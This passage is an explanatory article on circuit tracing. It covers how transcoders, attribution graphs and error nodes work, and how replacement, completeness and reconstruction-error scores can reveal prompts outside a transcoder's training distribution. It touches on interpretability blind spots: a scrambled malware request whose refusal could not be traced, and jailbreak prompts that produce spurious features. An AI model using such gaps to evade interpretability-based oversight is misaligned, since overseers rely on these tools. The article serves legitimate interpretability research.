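# Checking whether a prompt lies outside a transcoder's training distribution in circuit tracing

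## What is being traced, and what makes a prompt unfamiliar?

Circuit tracing is a technique for explaining how a language model arrived at a particular output. For a given prompt, it produces a graph of the concepts active inside the model, with arrows showing how strongly each one influenced the others and the next word. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the internal computations of neural networks as well as their behaviour. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, introduced the version in *Circuit Tracing* that several other groups have since re-implemented.

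The graph in circuit tracing describes a substitute for the language model, in which a more readable component, the transcoder, replaces part of the network. Researchers train the transcoder on a particular body of text. On a prompt unlike that text, it may imitate the original network poorly, and the graph may then explain very little. Researchers can take several measurements on a single prompt that might indicate this problem. The quantities measured depend on how the substitute works.

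### Inside a transformer

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, stacks of layers through which these vectors pass. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Layers add to it and never overwrite it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the rule for one layer, which in simplified form is:

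h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the stream after layer ℓ, so the final vector is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added.

Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes weights over the tokens so far, called the attention pattern, and brings in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a larger set of units called neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back down. Most models also rescale the stream to a standard size before each attention and MLP step, but the equation leaves this out.

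Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for better units to use as the nodes of a graph.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a second, wider network that imitates an MLP layer while using only a few of its units at a time. These units are called features, many of which match a recognisable concept, and the full set is called a dictionary. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to analyse circuits in GPT-2 small, which has about 120 million. They found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the more common kind of dictionary. An SAE reconstructs its own input vector, so its features describe what the model represents at that point. A transcoder predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so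 its features describe what the layer does.

The arithmetic is short. For an MLP input x, the transcoder computes

z = f(Ex + b)
ŷ = Dz + c

The encoder matrix E determines which directions in x switch each feature on, and the activation function f sets most entries of z to zero. Each remaining entry is the strength of one active feature. The decoder matrix D turns those strengths into a predicted output ŷ. During training the language model stays fixed, and the transcoder's own parameters change so as to minimise

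‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where y is the true MLP output. The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss. The right-hand term is a sparsity penalty that grows with the total activation of the features, and λ sets its weight. (Some designs drop the penalty and simply cap the number of active features.) These two aims pull against each other. With a weaker penalty the reconstruction improves, but more features fire on each token and the result becomes harder to read. So a useful transcoder leaves some error even on its own training text.

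Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders of this basic kind, with 163,840 features for each layer of the open Qwen-3 models. Theirs are per-layer transcoders (PLTs): a feature reads the input of one MLP and writes only to that MLP's output. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a feature reads at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The prediction for layer ℓ then sums contributions from all features at or below it:

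ŷ(ℓ) = Σ D(k→ℓ) z(k), over all layers k ≤ ℓ

Researchers train all the layers of a CLT jointly. This takes more compute, since a model with L layers needs L(L+1)/2 decoders, but it produces simpler graphs. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found that the PLT graph contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next. The CLT graph collapsed them into features at layer 1. This makes the graph easier to follow, but if the original model does amplify the concept step by step, the CLT graph doesn't show this.

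### From replacement model to attribution graph

The first construction, the replacement model, is the original model with every MLP output replaced by the transcoder's reconstruction and attention left unchanged. It is a complete language model made of interpretable parts, but it often predicts a different next token from the original because small errors in early layers alter the inputs to later ones.

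For a single prompt there is a way round this. The researcher runs the original model once, records everything, and builds a local replacement model with some corrections:

- At every layer and token, it adds back the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction.
- It holds the attention patterns at their recorded values.
- It does the same with the denominators that the model uses to rescale the stream.

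On that prompt, every activation and output of the local replacement model exactly equals the original model's. This is true by construction, however bad the transcoder is, so the match is no evidence that the features describe the computation well. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate farther from that point.

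What the corrections do provide is linearity. With attention and rescaling fixed, the path from one feature's output to another feature's input consists only of additions and multiplications by constants. The influence of a source s on a target t is then

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) sums every direct route between the two, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads. All the influences arriving at a feature add up to its total input, before the activation function decides whether it fires.

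The attribution graph maps these influences. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the candidate outputs and the error nodes. A full graph can have millions of edges, so researchers prune it. By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, which cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold.

A good graph lets a reader follow a model's answer back to the words that caused it. In a 2025 collaboration between Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues traced the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in" through Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. The tokens activated "Texas" features, which activated features for saying "Austin". There was also a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

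### Why error nodes are dead ends

Error nodes hold the differences that the local replacement model adds back. If an MLP writes 3 units along some direction and the transcoder accounts for 2 of them, the error node for that layer and token holds the missing unit. The error node has outgoing edges because that unit contributes to later features and to the output.

An error node has no incoming edges, and Ameisen and colleagues write that error nodes "pop out of nowhere". To draw an edge into a feature, the method measures how far earlier nodes push the residual stream along the direction that the feature's encoder responds to. An error node has no encoder. It is a vector obtained by subtraction after the original model has run, and the local replacement model treats it as a constant. The original model's MLP did compute the part of its output that the transcoder misses from its input, but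 the transcoder doesn't explain that computation in readable terms, so the graph has nothing to connect to the error node.

Tracing backwards from an output therefore stops at every error node it reaches. A few error nodes on side branches do little harm, but if they sit on the main path, the explanation ends there.

### Three meanings of "off-distribution"

An input is off-distribution, or out-of-distribution, when it differs from what a network was trained on. This can mean at least three things here, because circuit tracing involves more than one network.

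**The prompt is unlike the dictionary's training text.** This is the meaning that matters for trusting a graph, and the only one called "distribution shift" here. Almost every prompt is new word for word, so the issue is how much the kind of text differs from the training text, if at all. Training constrains a transcoder only on the activations that its training text produced. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a cross-layer transcoder with zero error on that text could have learned a different function from the MLPs it imitates, and so make large errors on other inputs. They hoped that training on broad data would reduce this risk.

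The CLTs for the paper's two models had different training data. The smaller model, an 18-layer research model, had gone through only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of general text. Its CLT also used only pretraining text, about 3 billion tokens for the largest version. The other model was Claude 3.5 Haiku, which *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes as Anthropic's "lightweight production model". Haiku's CLT used a mix of pretraining data and data from finetuning, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The largest run used about 16 billion tokens. A prompt laid out as a chat is therefore more likely to be unfamiliar to the 18-layer model's CLT than to Haiku's.

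A transcoder takes as input the residual stream at one token position, rather than text, and Ameisen and colleagues shuffled their training data at the level of single tokens. Unfamiliarity is therefore a property of individual activations, and one prompt can produce both familiar and unfamiliar ones. Barez and colleagues judge that tests of cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) under distribution shift are still inadequate, because the published measurements of how well replacement models match the original models come from short sequences like those used in training.

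**The prompt is unlike the original model's training text.** Such a prompt is unfamiliar to the language model itself, whichever dictionary is attached to it. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) study this case in *At the Edge of Understanding*, using sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders. They treat typos and jailbreak prompts (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) as out-of-distribution for the language model, and report that these inputs activate more spurious concepts in the model.

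This is easily confused with distribution shift because the two usually occur together. A dictionary is trained on a sample of much the same material as its model, so text that was rare in the model's training tends to be rare in the dictionary's. But text that was rare in the dictionary's training may be common in the model's. For example, an assistant model has been trained on plenty of chat, while a dictionary trained on web pages may have been trained on none. The most widely available open tool is the PyPI package *circuit-tracer*. Its project page includes a demonstration that traces an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2 using transcoders made for the base model. In that setup, a prompt may be entirely familiar to the model but lie outside the dictionary's training distribution.

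**The replacement model produces unfamiliar activations itself.** When it runs without corrections, each transcoder reads a residual stream already altered by earlier reconstruction errors. Ameisen and colleagues call these inputs "off-distribution" too, since the transcoders were trained only on activations from the original model. This can happen even on an ordinary prompt. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) provides an example from an image classifier. The classifier performed about as well as the original when transcoders were swapped into only the last layers, but worse when they were swapped in across all layers and all image patches.

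An attribution graph doesn't have this drift because the local replacement model restores the true activations after every layer. Each transcoder therefore receives the same input as the original MLP, and an error node contains only the transcoder's own error at that layer and token. A wrong answer from the uncorrected replacement model reflects both these errors and their effects on later layers. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses "reconstruction" for how well a transcoder matches the MLP's output and "replacement" for how well the whole substitute model matches the original. An ordinary prompt can score reasonably on reconstruction and badly on replacement.

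Changing the model can also cause a mismatch, even if the text stays the same. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reports a test in which researchers edited a model's weights and then used a CLT made for the unedited version. The edit worsened the graph scores that measure how much the features account for. The researchers then trained corrections to the CLT, totaling about 2.6 billion parameters, on the edited model's activations over general Wikipedia text, but the scores recovered very little. A poor graph from a finetuned or edited model may therefore have nothing to do with the prompt.

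### A refusal with no visible origin

The clearest published example of the problem is a failure that Ameisen and colleagues describe among the limitations of their method. They gave the model a request for malware with scrambled spelling and scattered capital letters. The model refused, and they tried to trace the refusal back to the words that had triggered it.

The graph showed features related to refusing at the start of the assistant's turn, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. The refusal could be traced back to the request but no further, so the graph could not show whether the model had pieced together the harmful meaning or had reacted to something more superficial, such as the odd spelling.

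Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this "may not be surprising", because the prompt was far from typical, so the CLT was likely to predict the model's activity badly. That is a reasonable interpretation, and the location of the error nodes supports it, since they were concentrated at the strange tokens, while the dictionary still found meaningful features at the ordinary ones. But Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how far the prompt was from the training text or test whether that distance caused the errors.

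Other explanations are possible. The original model may also have had little training on text like this, which may have made its own activity disorderly. Or sparse features may poorly capture how the model recovers words from jumbled letters, on any text; Barez and colleagues note that CLTs do worse on complex reasoning and arithmetic than on factual recall and syntax. Error nodes also appear on less unusual prompts, and Lindsey and colleagues, in the multi-laboratory collaboration, found them too common in many graphs for the important circuits to be traced. Tracing the same request in ordinary spelling would have shown whether the scrambling was the cause, but Ameisen and colleagues report no such comparison.

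## How much of the graph comes from error nodes?

Tracing stops at error nodes, so one way to judge a graph is to measure how much of the influence on the output starts at them. Counting error nodes would not help, because every prompt has one per layer and token position, and many of these barely affect the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure the influence and use the resulting scores to compare dictionaries and to flag prompts on which their method works badly.

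Error nodes can have too much influence to ignore, at least in circuits built from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes SAE circuits in which removing the error nodes on the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

### From single edges to total influence

An edge in the graph records only the direct influence of one node on another. Most nodes also act on the output through other nodes, so the measure has to add up every path. The calculation starts from a table of edge weights, with one row for each receiving node and one column for each sending node. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every weight and then divide each row by its total:

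A(t, s) = |weight of the edge from s to t| / sum of |weights of all edges into t|

From here on, A means this normalized matrix. Its entry A(t, s) is the share of t's input that comes from s, so the shares for each feature or output add up to 1. Tokens and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along two-step paths. If a token supplies half of a feature's input, and that feature supplies a fifth of the output's input, the path from token to output has strength 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. Adding them all up gives

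B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The sum has a finite number of terms, because influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones and no path can loop. B(t, s) is the total influence of s on t by all routes.

B(output, s) is the probability that a random walk passes through s. The walk starts at the output and moves backwards through the graph, choosing each input with a probability equal to its share, until it reaches a token or an error node.

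A model usually has several plausible next tokens, each with its own row in B. Ameisen and colleagues average these rows, weighting each by its token's probability. The *circuit-tracer* library by Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability. Suppose "Austin" has probability 0.7 and "Dallas" 0.2, and error nodes supply 40% of the influence on "Austin" and 70% of that on "Dallas". The weighted average is (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.70) / 0.9, or about 47%. Using only the top token would give 40%, so the two methods can give different scores when the probability is spread over several tokens.

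Ameisen and colleagues tested whether B is a sensible measure of importance. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence predicted the size of the change better than its direct edge to the output did, and its activation strength was the worst predictor of the three. They also compared the influence of one feature on another with the effect of switching off the earlier one, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. They switched off only features, not error nodes, so the results support B's ranking of features more directly than the total it assigns to error.

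### Error share, replacement and completeness

Every backward walk ends at a token or an error node, so the influence on the output divides between them:

Replacement score = sum of B(output, token) over all tokens

Error share = sum of B(output, error node) over all error nodes = 1 − replacement score

With a replacement score of 1, every path would lead back to the prompt through features alone.

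Completeness is about single steps and not whole paths. For each node v that has inputs, let f(v) be the share of its input that comes from tokens and features. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the score as a weighted average of these shares:

Completeness = Σ B(output, v) f(v) / Σ B(output, v)

The sums run over all features and the output itself, which has a weight of 1. Features that influence the output more strongly count for more.

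A graph with one token and two features is enough to show how the scores behave. These are the input shares, which make up the rows of A:

| Node | From f2 | From f1 | From the token | From error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | – | – | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| f2 | – | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Output | 0.6 | 0.3 | – | 0.1 |

Feature f2 reaches the output only directly, so its influence is 0.6. Feature f1 has a direct edge and a path through f2, which gives 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6. The rest follows from these two numbers:

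- Replacement score: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.54
- Error share: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.46
- Completeness: (1 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.6 + 0.6) = 0.79

If an odd token replaces the ordinary one, the transcoder reconstructs the activations there badly, and f1 gets 0.3 of its input from the token and 0.7 from error. With the rest of the graph unchanged, the replacement score falls from 0.54 to 0.24, while completeness falls only from 0.79 to 0.65.

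The difference follows from an exact relation between the scores:

error share = (1 − completeness) × L

L is the sum of the weights in the completeness average, and it equals 2.2 in both versions of the example. It is also the average number of steps a backward walk takes before it stops. So 1 − completeness is the average risk of reaching an error node at each step, and the error share is the risk over the whole walk. Because L is at least 1, the replacement score falls at least as far as completeness does if an unfamiliar prompt leaves L unchanged. But the replacement score may also vary more among ordinary prompts, so it isn't necessarily the better detector.

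Programs may also differ in which nodes they include in the completeness average. Zhuo and colleagues include only nodes that have inputs. A program that also included tokens and error nodes, and counted each as fully explained because no error feeds into it, would report completeness scores of 0.86 for the ordinary graph and 0.76 for the odd one. The replacement score would stay the same. Anyone comparing completeness scores from two programs should first check which nodes the scoring code includes and how it counts them.

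### What scores do ordinary prompts get?

Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 short passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text, excluding its books. They picked nontrivial target tokens at random. In one passage, apparently from a patent, the model has to continue "the optical fiber 104 is optically" with "coupled". Switching from PLTs to CLTs improved average scores the most, and larger dictionaries improved them further, with diminishing returns. The exact figures in the table below come from a single prompt they chose as an illustration.

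Zhuo and colleagues, at ByteDance, scored 100 prompts on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They kept a prompt only if the model's top prediction was correct, the target word was fairly rare and had not already appeared in the prompt, and the model was less than about 82% confident. They trained four CLTs that differ in how they limit the number of active features. Their own method, Cross-Layer TopK, fixes the total number of active features for each token but not how they are divided among the layers. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports rounded scores for an open-source training library but does not identify the prompts used.

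| Source | Model | Dictionary | Prompts | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features | 1 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | 18-layer research model | PLTs, 10 million features | 1 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, Cross-Layer TopK | 100 | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | CLT, JumpReLU | 100 | 0.589 | 0.897 |
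| Draye and colleagues | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs | not stated | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |

Even a good dictionary leaves a large error share on ordinary text. The share is 38% for Cross-Layer TopK, the best of the four dictionaries. Draye and colleagues also show a GPT-2 graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' with a replacement score of 0.77, so nearly a quarter of the influence comes from error nodes even on a very simple sentence.

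Completeness differs little between good dictionaries and worse ones. Across the four CLTs that Zhuo and colleagues trained, it ranges from 0.889 to 0.902, while the replacement score ranges from 0.577 to 0.617. The contrast is much larger in Ameisen and colleagues' comparison of CLT and PLT graphs, where completeness differs by 0.02 and the replacement score by 0.24. If they computed completeness by the formula above, L is about 2 for the CLT graph and 2.9 for the PLT graph. A walk through the PLT graph would then take more steps, with a nearly equal risk of error at each step.

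These figures come from favourable conditions. Zhuo and colleagues drew their prompts from the same distribution as the CLT's training data, and the 260 passages resemble the pretraining text used to train the 18-layer model's CLT. The averages give an idea of what to expect from familiar text, but not of how far an unfamiliar prompt would fall below them.

### Why scores from different dictionaries don't compare

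A single cutoff score is unlikely to identify good graphs for every dictionary. As the table shows, a score depends partly on how well the dictionary fits the prompt and partly on how the dictionary works.

The number of active features has a large effect on the replacement score. Among the four CLTs from Zhuo and colleagues, the JumpReLU version had the worst reconstruction but the second-best replacement score. They attribute the high score to its 452 active features per token, compared with 360 for Cross-Layer TopK, because more features create more paths around the error nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* describes the extreme case, a graph built from all the neurons of the original MLPs. Its replacement score is exactly 1.0 because it leaves nothing out, but it is far too dense to read. When the neurons were cut down to a practical 10–100 active units per token, Google's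 Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the neurons on 30 prompts, but TopK transcoders did not.

The share lost to error nodes also grows with path length. If features and tokens supply 80% of the input at every node, a two-step path keeps 0.8² = 64% of its strength and a four-step path keeps 41%. On a prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from token to output was 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. Part of a CLT's advantage in replacement score therefore comes from its shorter paths, even when those paths skip steps that the original model takes.

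Some transcoder designs improve reconstruction without improving the replacement score. Lindsey and colleagues tested transcoders with a skip connection, an extra linear route from the MLP's input to its output. On GPT-2, these reconstructed MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs with the same number of active features, but their replacement scores were no better. Lindsey and colleagues attribute this to the skip connection also carrying forward errors from earlier layers. Everything the skip connection carries counts toward reconstruction, but the replacement score includes only what can be traced to features or tokens.

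Small choices in the set-up can also shift the numbers. GPT-2 produces abnormally large activations on the first token of any text, which distorted the scores in tests by Lindsey and colleagues. They fixed this by adding an end-of-text token to the start of each prompt and leaving it out of the attribution. Without this correction, an ordinary prompt might look unusual just because of its first token.

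A new prompt's score is therefore informative only when compared with scores that the same program computed for reference prompts, using the same dictionary and settings.

### Influence that cancels out

The calculation of B begins by discarding plus and minus signs, which is necessary for the shares to add up to 1. The scores therefore don't account for positive and negative influences that cancel in the model.

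Suppose a feature receives +3 from a token, +2 from one error node and −2 from another. The errors cancel, so the feature's total input is 3. Because the score uses absolute values, it still counts 4 of 7 units, or 57%, as error. The error share can therefore be high even when the errors have little net effect.

The opposite case is more worrying. Another feature receives +10 from a token, −9 from an earlier feature and +1 from an error node. The error node supplies only 1 of the 20 units of absolute input, or 5%, but it supplies half of the net input of 2. If the feature needs a net input of 1.5 to switch on, it fires only because of the error node, whose contribution can't be explained from the graph.

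Ameisen and colleagues mention the alternative of setting negative weights to zero. In the examples above, this would change the error's share of the input from 57% to 40% and from 5% to 9%. It solves neither problem, and it removes inhibition from the score. For the few features that matter most to an explanation, a better check is to add up their signed inputs and see whether they would still fire without the error nodes.

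### Where does the error enter?

The replacement score also reduces the whole graph to one number, so it can't distinguish an odd token from a transcoder that does badly in the last layer. In a variant of the worked example's ordinary graph, the token is unremarkable but the transcoder does badly in the last layer. Error supplies 0.60 of the output's input, f2 0.27 and f1 0.13. The replacement score is 0.24, the same as with the odd token.

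| | Ordinary graph | Odd token | Weak last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error entering at f1 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.05 |
| Error entering at f2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Error entering at the output | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Error share | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Replacement score | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Completeness | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

The first three rows distinguish the two cases. All of the extra error enters at f1 with the odd token and at the output with the weak last layer. In the second case, errors further back matter less than before, because less of the influence passes through the features they feed. Completeness also differs, but neither 0.65 nor 0.50 alone is enough to locate the extra error.

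The same breakdown is easy to compute for a real graph, because B already contains each error node's influence on the output. The researcher can add up this influence in two ways:

- Error influence of a token = sum of B(output, error node) over all layers at that position
- Error influence of a layer = sum of B(output, error node) over all positions in that layer

Both sets of totals add up to the error share. The prompt doesn't have to be traced again, because the graph that *circuit-tracer* returns includes the full matrix of direct effects. For a suspicious prompt, a grid of layers against tokens is most useful, because it can reveal a problem confined to a few layers at a single word. Ameisen and colleagues described error nodes filling the scrambled tokens in the scrambled malware request, and such a grid would have quantified this.

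Grouping error nodes like this has precedents. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in an image-generating diffusion model, merges the error nodes from all positions into one node per layer and stream (the model processes text and images in separate streams). This makes the graph smaller but hides which position was responsible, so the token totals must be computed before merging to detect an odd word. For a long conversation, larger units may be easier to read. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) uses a single set of features for each turn of a dialogue. Its graphs come from sparse autoencoders rather than transcoders, but token totals from a transcoder graph could be summed over each turn in a similar way.

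Error is uneven even on familiar text, so the totals need careful interpretation. Every path ends at the last token of the prompt, so error at that position is likely to contribute noticeably whatever the prompt contains. Error also varies by layer. With a fixed number of features per layer, Zhuo and colleagues found that their CLT left 5–12% of the variance unexplained in the first few layers but over 40% in layers 15–19. A peak in the middle layers may therefore be normal for that CLT, and the researcher needs the same breakdown for reference prompts to tell whether it is.

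An error's cause may also lie at an earlier token, because a strange word can, through attention, produce strange activations several tokens later. Replacing that word with an ordinary one and recomputing the grid would show whether the later errors depend on it.

### What does pruning do to the scores?

All the scores so far describe full graphs, but researchers mostly look at pruned ones. When Ameisen and colleagues score a pruned graph, they count the removed nodes as error. They illustrate the effect on one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym:

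| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

The threshold is roughly the share of influence that the remaining nodes must account for. Going from 0.95 to the default removes three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 0.17. That is a reasonable tradeoff for a graph that fits on a screen, but the drop is larger than the fall from 0.79 to 0.65 that the odd token caused in the worked example.

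Lindsey and colleagues describe the bookkeeping. When they remove a feature, they add its outgoing influence to the error node at the same layer and token position, and then compute the replacement score as usual. In the worked example, removing f2 from the ordinary graph turns its 0.6 of the output's input into error. Only the path through f1 remains, and the replacement score drops to 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The odd token produced exactly the same score without any pruning. (Lindsey and colleagues add the influence before they take absolute values, so in a real graph a removed feature and an existing error of opposite sign can partly cancel.)

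It is therefore best to compute the scores and the error grid on the full graph and prune afterwards. If only pruned graphs are available, all the graphs being compared need to have been pruned with the same threshold. Even then, a fixed threshold removes more from some graphs than from others. *DifFRACT* used the same 80% influence threshold for image features and text features, and kept a median of 310 nodes in the image graphs and 493 in the text graphs, because influence was more evenly spread in the text graphs.

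Pruning can also change which dictionary appears better. Lindsey and colleagues compared ways to produce a graph of a given size using ReLU CLTs on GPT-2. Replacement scores were highest when the dictionary had roughly five to ten times as many active features as the final graph needed and the graph was then pruned. A very sparse dictionary with no pruning and a very dense one with heavy pruning both scored worse.

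A pruned graph is also a poor guide to the error share because, in the pseudocode that Ameisen and colleagues published, error nodes are subject to the same cutoff as features. Hundreds of small error nodes can each miss the cutoff and disappear, even if together they supply much of the influence. A graph with few visible error nodes may therefore still have a low replacement score. The hand-drawn diagrams in published case studies differ even more from the full graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score them because they often leave out necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that recognise a maths problem.

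On long prompts, a limit on the number of feature nodes can prune the graph. The default limit in *circuit-tracer* is 7,500, according to its PyPI documentation, and Hanna and Ameisen used the same limit in their study of planning. The number of active features grows in proportion to prompt length, so with 360 active features per token, as in Cross-Layer TopK, a prompt of 21 tokens already exceeds the limit. When Ameisen and colleagues build large graphs step by step, starting from the most influential nodes, they treat unexplored nodes as errors. A long prompt can therefore have a higher error share than a short one simply because the program explored a smaller fraction of its nodes before stopping. Reference prompts should be about as long as the prompt under test, or short enough that none of them reaches the limit.

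## What does reconstruction error show, token by token?

An error node's influence on the output depends on how much of the MLP's output the transcoder missed and on how much the later layers use the missing part. Reconstruction error measures only the amount missed, so it can reveal a badly fitted token even if that token barely affects the answer. Computing it takes only one run of the model and doesn't require building a graph.

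For layer ℓ and token t, the error is the true MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction:

e(ℓ,t) = y(ℓ,t) − ŷ(ℓ,t)

The error node holds this vector, whose squared length, ‖e(ℓ,t)‖², is the raw reconstruction error. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so a 20-token prompt gives 520 of these errors.

With a cross-layer transcoder, the layer with a large reconstruction error may not be the layer where the missing feature belongs. The prediction for layer 12 includes contributions from features at all earlier layers, so a large error there may come from a layer-5 feature that failed to fire.

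### What to divide by

Raw errors are hard to compare, because activations in one layer can be orders of magnitude larger than in another. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, ran into this when they trained more than 400 open SAEs, and a set of transcoders, for Google's Gemma 2 models. The usual solution is to divide the error by some measure of size, and there are at least three candidates:

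- **The token's own activation:** ‖e‖² / ‖y‖².
- **The variance over a dataset:** ‖e‖² divided by the average of ‖y − ȳ‖², where ȳ is the layer's mean output. Lieberum and colleagues average this over many tokens and call it the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). A dictionary that always predicted the mean would have an FVU of 1.
- **The typical error:** ‖e‖² divided by the median error on the training data. Suresh and colleagues use this for SAEs, as one half of an "energy score" that also includes feature activity.

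The choice can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Suppose that a layer's outputs have a variance of 50 and its median error is 5:

| | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared length of the MLP output | 4 | 400 |
| Squared error | 2 | 40 |
| Error / own squared length | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Error / dataset variance | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| Error / median error | 0.4 | 8 |

Token A looks bad when its error is divided by its own activation, because the transcoder missed half of the MLP's output there, though that output was very small. Token B looks bad on the other two measures because its error is twenty times larger, although the transcoder captured 90% of the output. Dividing by the token's own activation tends to flag tokens on which the MLP does almost nothing, while a dataset denominator tends to flag tokens with unusually large outputs. A dataset denominator is easier to interpret when comparing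 tokens within a layer, because it is the same for all of them and a high score always means a large error. However, a poor dictionary has a high median error, so dividing by the median makes its individual errors look normal.

The average also depends on whether you average the per-token ratios or divide the total error by the total squared length. For the two tokens with ratios 0.50 and 0.10, the first method gives 0.30 and the second gives 42/404, or about 0.10.

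### What an average hides

Ameisen and colleagues report a normalized mean reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest CLT on the 18-layer model (10 million features) and 21.7% for the largest Haiku CLT (30 million features). Lindsey and colleagues found that per-layer transcoders with a skip connection left 22.6% of the variance unexplained on GPT-2. Errors of this size are normal for these dictionaries. The higher error on Haiku doesn't mean that its prompts were less familiar, since the two CLTs were trained to reproduce the computations of different models.

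An average for one prompt can look normal even if the dictionary fails on the words that matter. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, 18 with an error of 0.15 and two with an error of 0.9. The average is

(18 × 0.15 + 2 × 0.9) / 20 = 0.225

This average is close to the Haiku figure, yet two tokens are almost entirely unexplained. If those two are the name and the verb that the question depends on, the graph may be useless. The problem is worse in longer prompts, because with 198 well-reconstructed tokens and the same two poorly reconstructed ones, the average falls to about 0.16.

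The full grid of errors by layer and token avoids this. The maximum error, or the average over the worst few tokens, is a reasonable summary if you first compare each error with errors for the same layer in reference prompts.

### Very large activations

Dataset variance is a poor denominator for reconstruction error when a few activations are enormous. Many language models produce massive activations, which are extreme values in a handful of dimensions, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how these affect the scores of SAEs on the residual stream. In the middle layers of ten models, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. The SAEs reconstructed this direction almost perfectly, so their overall scores were excellent even when they reconstructed everything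 else badly.

If w is the share of variance along the dominant direction, and the error along it is negligible, then

FVU outside the dominant direction ≈ overall FVU / (1 − w)

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The same arithmetic can hide a badly reconstructed token. In GPT-2, w was 0.97, so everything outside the dominant direction made up 3% of the variance. If the SAE reconstructed none of that part of a typical token's activation, the token's error would still be only about 0.03. Delisle and Tan studied SAEs, not transcoders, but early MLP layers write the massive activations, so transcoder errors at those layers are probably subject to the same distortion.

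Leaving out the first position is the simplest remedy, but it doesn't always work. It reduced w from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but w remained at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. A more general remedy is to remove the dominant direction from both the error and the activations before dividing, as Delisle and Tan do for their corrected score.

The first token can also create a false alarm. If the denominator leaves it out but the prompt's scores include it, its error may look very large on every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues added an end-of-text token to GPT-2 prompts, which also remedies this problem and left the model's prediction loss unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues excluded beginning-of-text and end-of-text tokens from the training data for the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, so a large error on one of these tokens gives no information about the prompt.

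### Errors that depend on position

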